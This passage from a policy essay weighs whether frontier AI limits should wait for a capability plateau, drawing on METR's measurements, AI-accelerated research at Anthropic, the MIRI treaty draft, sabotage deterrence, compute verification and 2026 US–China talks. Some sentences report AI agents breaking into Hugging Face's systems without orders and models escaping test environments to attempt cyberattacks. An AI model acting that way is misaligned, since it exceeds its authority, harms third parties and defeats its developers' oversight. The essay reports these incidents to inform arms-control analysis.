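If the horizon starts at 16 hours, a 20-fold increase would bring it to about eight weeks of full-time work, and a 180-fold increase to nearly a year and a half. On Lee's figures, the horizon already grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

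A 20-fold increase in the time horizon would not make an army 20 times stronger, or even make its missiles more accurate. METR's tasks most closely resemble hacking and AI development. For most other purposes, armed forces would still have to buy equipment, connect the models to it and train people to use them. They would also want far more than 50% reliability, and METR does not report a time horizon for 99% reliability because measuring one would require many more tasks.

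The trend may not last either. The 19,000-fold figure in the table is calculated correctly, but it is a poor forecast because almost any exponential trend produces absurd numbers when extended far enough.

Fast progress is a bigger problem for some agreements than for others, depending on what they limit. SALT I could survive rapid changes in missiles because it counted launchers, which changed slowly. An AI agreement with limits based on what the best models could do when talks began might be out of date before anyone signed it.

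### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Better models have generally needed more computing power, and companies cannot increase their spending on it indefinitely. A budget that grows by 75% a year is about sixteen times as large after five years. Investors may refuse to fund that growth before then, and even companies willing to spend the money have to wait for power stations, transmission lines and chip factories, which take years to build.

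Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Companies have improved their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a computer rewards correct answers. When this used a small share of their computing power, companies could expand it very quickly. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. It also works best in areas like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how AI progress depends on computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

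A language model does not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence at all, and he may be right. But a model that could reliably break into computer networks might worry governments even if it could not run a household. LeCun's argument therefore gives little assurance that language models will stop improving before they become a security problem.

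A large panel of experts wrote the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report with the backing of about 30 governments. According to the report, AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research.

### AI research done by AI

The main evidence for acceleration came out in November. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted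 for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

Anthropic had already published estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, that were somewhat lower than METR's figure but pointed in the same direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls a figure of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a later Haiku model.

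Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the material could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have a different explanation for the acceleration, attributing much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does.

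Parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up can become bottlenecks. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. They may have overestimated, but both figures could be right if AI sped up only part of the work. Suppose it made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged. The whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time, so progress would double. Even if AI did its part instantly, progress would be only about 2.2 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the remaining 45%. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

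METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some independent support for a real effect. In this pilot experiment, researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one task, and faster progress in one kind of programming may not speed up a whole company's research by the same amount.

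METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their time estimates. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives slightly less than even odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most expect them in a few years, not months.

### Results from everyday work

Using evidence from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on the ECI and METR's tests give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an employee who knows the work may finish up to ten times faster than the people METR hired, but even a tenfold correction would leave the forecasts three to four times as high as his estimates. He also finds that the length of task that models complete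 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own summary of its November data looks more favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimated success rates for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
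| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Unless the mix of tasks had changed, the length of task they could handle at that fairly low level of success had more than doubled in seven months. Naam and OpenAI can both be right if models are succeeding more often at harder work but still making too many mistakes on short jobs. The results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

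Other tests point to similar weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. METR also tested models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 for each attempt, the two best models found further improvements of 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated very roughly that each 1% costs $2,500 when people do the work, so $10,000 would have bought about 4%. But these were models from earlier in 2026, and newer ones may do better.

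These results suggest that AI is less useful in practice than its test scores imply, and that its usefulness may be growing more slowly than those scores. None of them is evidence of a plateau, because a technology can still be far from maturity when its first users find it unreliable.

### Whether anyone would recognise a plateau

AI development has several stages, and one can stall while another advances. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI measures how well it does this on text the model has not seen. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the company's published results showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours, mostly because of improvements in later training. Pretraining results improved again from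 GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. If the curve is roughly right, a government that watched only pretraining would have concluded in 2025 that AI had levelled off.

Secrecy makes a plateau harder to identify. METR's estimate for Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Without them, thezvi notes, the data could fit a single jump followed by the old pace. A government that saw a rival's public models level off might not know whether the rival had stopped improving or had stopped releasing its best work, so it could not safely treat the pause as a stalemate.

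Faster research may also make a lead more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a company three months ahead has a lead equal to six months at the old pace. In the bargaining example at the start, a larger prize leaves less room for a deal, although a more dangerous race also makes failing to agree worse.

### A plateau above the danger

A plateau in performance would not stop AI from changing what armies and criminals can do, because use could keep spreading and costs could keep falling. In October the heaviest tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the median researcher used $2,400 worth. If prices fell by 90%, the median researcher's budget would buy what only the heaviest users have now, even if the models did not improve. The self-guiding drones in Ukraine do not need a frontier model, but they became important once both armies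 could build them in large numbers.

The level at which AI performance plateaus matters even more. If governments want to prevent a capability, such as AI that can take down a country's power grid, waiting for a plateau won't help them. They need no limit on developing the capability if AI levels off below that point. If it levels off above that point, the capability will already exist by the time they see the plateau. Governments could still limit who has the capability or how they use it, but that is a different aim and may be harder to achieve.

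Supporters of waiting can answer that nobody yet knows which capabilities will be dangerous. An early limit might prevent useful work and miss the real threat, as some of the rules made before the First World War did. This is a good reason to draft limits carefully and review them often, but a weaker reason to wait for a plateau, since governments can learn what a technology does long before it stops improving.

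Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a late agreement. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other but could not expect to escape retaliation. That year's agreements left this danger in place and tried to make the standoff more stable. They could come late because both countries could survive under this threat as long as deterrence held, though the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the two countries also needed luck.

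Deterrence may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons because it depends on leaders who decide whether to attack and who fear retaliation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had ordered the attack. The threat of retaliation might make developers more careful, but it cannot deter an attack they never intended. A thief could also copy a model and run it elsewhere, whereas stealing a missile yields only one weapon. The nuclear precedent is more relevant when the danger comes from a government's deliberate use of AI, and in that case rivals might still agree on limits after the capability exists.

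In 1952, Vannevar Bush suggested a mutual promise not to test hydrogen bombs. His proposal is a closer parallel for governments that want to stop a capability from appearing. It could work only until one side tested the weapon. Later agreements could limit nuclear explosions, but by then hydrogen bombs were already possible.

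## Proposals to limit frontier AI before a plateau

Several proposals would stop or slow frontier AI before dangerous capabilities appear, much as Bush's promise might have stopped the hydrogen bomb. Their supporters think waiting for a plateau is dangerous, but they disagree about whether governments should talk, sign a treaty or threaten each other.

### Kissinger and Allison's case for early talks

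In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued for early restraints on AI. Kissinger had steered the United States away from a MIRV ban in 1970 and later regretted it. The two men wrote that AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. Nuclear arms control took decades, but they thought restraints on AI had to come before countries built it into their security systems. They also saw a brief opportunity for a deal while only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models.

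Kissinger and Allison did not want a pause. They compared Elon Musk's call for a six-month halt, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, with failed plans from the 1940s. In 1946 the United States offered to transfer its atomic weapons to a UN authority if every other country gave up building them, and the Soviet Union refused. They argued that no great power had ever given up a new technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The hydrogen bomb fits that rule well. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, because both superpowers agreed not to test missile defences in space while some officials still expected a great deal from them.

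In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed that President Biden and Xi Jinping discuss the risks of AI in private and set up an advisory group of scientists from both countries. They suggested that an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could follow. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

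Early talks address the Collingridge dilemma, because they start before armies and companies depend on the technology. But Kissinger and Allison said little about what the two countries should limit or how each could check that the other was complying. They acknowledged that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which can be counted, because much of its development happens in people's heads and its use is hard to observe.

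### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until developers can build it safely, which they think might take decades.

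The draft limits the total computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The last column below is based on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a leading AI chip of 2023.

| Size of training run | Rule | Roughly what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 10 chips for a month |
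| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 10 to 1,000 chips for a month |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 1,000 chips for a month |

The ban would stop companies from training new models on the scale of some that already exist, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could go on using existing models. The thresholds are set low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

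To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. They could use purchase records, electricity consumption, spies and surprise inspections to find hidden chips. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Countries that did not join could face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects. Governments would move to the full agreement in stages.

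Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, so the treaty's chip rules would limit something governments can find and count, as SALT I did with missile silos. The research ban is much harder to verify, because a few people with a modest number of chips may be able to discover a better training method. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, but the Soviet biological weapons network ran for sixteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected and exposed it.

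The United States would also lose its lead under the treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-month lead could be worth a great deal if AI soon speeds up AI research, and an American president might then refuse the treaty for the same reason that Nixon refused to give up MIRVs. The institute's researchers think their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

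### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed relying on threats. They argued that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would invite its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wanted governments to make clear what would provoke sabotage and to build data centres away from cities.

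This approach does not require the leading country to agree to give up its advantage, a requirement that blocked a MIRV ban. It also needs no inspectors, as long as each country's spies can see what the other is doing.

But nuclear retaliation can come after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the decisive stage of a project lasts four months, and the government threatening sabotage needs three months to recognise it and two more to act. The sabotage would come too late, and faster AI research would leave even less time. A government might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance and attack a nuclear-armed country over it. The plan therefore needs a shared understanding of which projects are dangerous, which is much of what a treaty would have to settle.

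Deterrence between governments also does little about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, published an essay on 22 November 2026 doubting that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Writing a limit that can change

A treaty on frontier AI would probably need to update its numerical limits long before its principles. SALT I set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met at least twice a year to discuss compliance and propose changes, but the commission could not change the agreement itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified way to add chemicals to its lists. Still, the rules that added novichok nerve agents did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after Russian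 agents used one in Salisbury, England.

If the parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for cutting a chemical already covered, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept such a vote on AI. The MIRI draft instead gives control to an Executive Council, which would begin with only those two countries. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster, but either member could presumably block a change. One remedy would be a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule unless both countries agree to stop it, so that a deadlock would tighten the limit instead of leaving it out of date.

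A short term lets governments accept a limit without having to predict what a technology will look like in twenty years. The 1899 declaration against bombing from balloons and the Interim Agreement on missiles each lasted five years for this reason. The danger is that a country will refuse to renew, as France did with the balloon ban once it had an airship. A country that had just made a breakthrough in AI would have a similar reason to let an agreement lapse. Even a two-year term could leave time for such a breakthrough.

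Treaties can also ban a purpose, as they do for biological weapons and blinding lasers. A promise never to develop AI for designing biological weapons would cover kinds of AI that nobody has invented yet. But a general model may acquire a dangerous skill without anyone intending it. For example, training a model to find and repair faults in software also teaches it much of what a hacker needs to know. A developer with no hostile purpose could therefore produce the capability that the rule was supposed to prevent.

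A limit on an activity avoids that problem because it does not depend on the developer's intentions. The test bans limited explosions, and the proposed MIRV ban would have limited flight tests. Such a limit works best when the activity is easy to detect and nobody can get the same result without it. Nuclear designers moved their tests underground after 1963 and continued their work. Under a limit on large training runs, AI companies could similarly put more effort into better algorithms, or use more computing power to run the models they already have.

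### An agreement to declare large training runs

An August 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks examines a more modest agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on specified chips. They would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size, but would not cap how powerful a model could become. The agreement is meant to warn each government before the other trains a very large model, so that neither mobilises in a panic after a surprise.

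National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the two countries, would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the figures did not match, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

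If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure invented for illustration, a run of that size would take about 32,000 chips like those in the table for 90 days. A cluster that large needs a lot of power and cooling, so satellite images and electricity records could help locate it. But finding the building would not show what the chips were doing, because the same cluster can train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence. The secretariat would therefore need records of how many chips were working together, how busy they were and how much data passed between them.

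The reports would also have to arrive quickly, because a country with 100,000 such chips could finish the run in about 29 days. If the secretariat compared records every three months, it might discover an undeclared run only after the model was ready.

### What the checking reveals

A rival could learn from the same records how quickly a country can concentrate its chips on one project, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the armed forces. The records could also reveal how a laboratory organises its training, which may be the laboratory's most valuable commercial secret. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between checking and secrecy. It is worse with AI than with missile silos because permitted and restricted work can happen on the same machines.

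Engineers hope to reduce the exposure with chips that can prove cryptographically how much computing they did without disclosing the details. War on the Rocks says such a system should meet a standard of "filterability", meaning that the secretariat learns only whether the inspected country is complying, and the country can confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that such a system would work against a government determined to cheat.

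Even narrow reports can reveal more than intended. If a laboratory's total chip use dropped for two weeks and then jumped, a rival might infer that a major experiment had ended and a new run had begun. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and equipment shipments, and analyse old reports again later with better AI. An advance in AI might therefore make cheating easier to detect but also make honest countries less willing to share data.

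Technical progress might not bring the two sides closer to agreement on these problems, because better analysis of computing records would make each record more revealing. In the 1963 dispute over seismic inspections, by contrast, better seismology let each side learn more about explosions from outside the other's borders, which reduced the need for visits.

### When better algorithms need less computing

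A computing threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every *h* months, then after *m* months it falls to

*C* = *C*₀ / 2^(*m*/*h*),

where *C*₀ is the amount needed at the start. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 work on language models Scher and colleagues cite, estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a wide margin of error. The table applies that rate to the invented threshold.

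| Years after signing | Computing needed for the same ability (FLOP) | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 60 |

If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, after two years a laboratory could match the original model with an eighth of the computation and would not have to declare it. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to monitor clusters of 4,000 chips, then 500, then 60. Far more companies and universities own clusters that small, so the secretariat would handle many more reports and see many more secrets. Newer chips would further reduce the numbers in the last column.

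The table probably overstates how smoothly this would happen. Some improvements save computing only in very large runs, and researchers need many chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The eight-month halving time may not last, but even halving every two years would reduce the requirement eightfold in six years. At the eight-month rate, the requirement would fall about tenfold in 27 months, the time it took to add novichoks to the chemical weapons lists.

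The definition of a training run would need updating too. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, so a rule that counted only initial training would miss it. A laboratory could also split one project among several companies or countries and keep each part below the threshold. The secretariat would then have to decide which parts belonged together, which may be harder than finding a secret cluster.

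An agreement to give warning could tolerate some of these failures better than the MIRI ban could. A missed run under the ban might produce the model it is meant to prevent, while under the warning agreement the other side would lose some notice. But as War on the Rocks acknowledges, a country that thought a large lead would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give its rival notice.

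### Cheating and a technology with too many uses

Some critics doubt that China would keep any serious promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written by a former leader of the State Department's work on arms control with Russia, describes China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low, although the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue. Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention show that the worry is reasonable. It is a good argument against an agreement that relies on promises alone, but a weaker one against limits on large clusters, because a country that cheated would have to hide chips, power lines and purchases.

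Vaynman and Volpe's objection is harder to answer, because military AI looks like civilian AI and AI has uses almost everywhere. Limits on training large models partly avoid this problem, because most businesses that use AI never train a frontier model. But this advantage would shrink if better algorithms let smaller clusters train equally capable models, as in the table above.

Lonergan, writing about the US–China talks in War on the Rocks (2026), adds that great powers will hesitate to accept constraints while AI is changing quickly and nobody knows how much military advantage it will bring. This closely resembles Müller's 1996 argument. It describes the present reluctance well, but the MIRV dispute suggests that more certainty would not necessarily help.

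### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the companies building frontier AI began to ask for limits themselves. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and that Musk endorsed the essay.

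*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for slower development after models had broken out of test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Outside evaluators could give regulators a better idea of how far a company's private models have advanced. But an evaluator who discovers a dangerous model at one company cannot make its competitors stop too. Pledges to slow development would also be easy to abandon, like the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958.

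Coordination between companies would leave out China. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss pacing frontier AI at their September talks. It suggested they start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing some research.

### The dialogue agreed in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China described both agreements as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and said it respected the American choice of words without adopting it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White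 House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November.

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid an accidental conflict. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and neither comes with verification or enforcement. She compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The superpowers used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

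The distinction matters because such measures can work before a technology matures. A government that agrees to telephone a rival after an accident gives up no weapon and does not need to know what AI will be able to do in five years. Countries can easily abandon such promises, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan points out that even a broken promise can give the other side some early warning.

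An incident channel could also help when an AI system attacks without any government's order. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

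That threshold would be hard to set. If the two countries reported only incidents that had already caused serious damage, the warning might come too late to stop the next one. But if they reported every escape from a test environment, each would reveal a good deal about its companies' security weaknesses. The countries would therefore have to decide how much to reveal even through this limited channel, though inspections of data centres would reveal much more.

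### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports mentioned a discussion between the presidents but no separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue formally met by its November deadline.

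Bessent reported the most specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI could not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would restrict many defensive guns and self-guided drones, but the second might restrict almost none of them.

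VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two countries would have to define a major action and decide how much a person must do. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may add very little judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He also said that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, so a strict rule would hinder that effort.

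China's account was broader and included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the same regional summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were not yet settled.

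The talks therefore began a confidence-building process but did not test whether either country would accept a limit. After the September summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had said that its modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA.

### What might bring China to a deal

McGuire's explanation is that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would tend to preserve the American lead. They conclude that Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both sides.

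The earlier bargaining example, in which a lead is worth 100 and each side loses 20 by racing, helps show when this could work. Suppose the United States gives itself a 75% chance of winning and China gives itself 70%. The United States then expects 55 from racing and China expects 50, so no split of 100 satisfies both. If a credible threat to cut off chips raised the American estimate to 80% and lowered the Chinese one to 50%, the United States would want at least 60 and China at least 30, which would leave room for a deal.

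But China would get at most 40 in that deal, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject an unequal result that looks permanent. Japan accepted a smaller share of battleships in 1922 only in return for concessions, and it still left the treaty later. A lasting AI agreement might likewise need to give China something, such as access to chips, or let the gap narrow on an agreed schedule. American critics would then object that the United States was helping its main rival catch up.

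The threat also has to be conditional. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent did not offer to relax the controls if both sides slowed development. He presented the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to threaten it with. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled.
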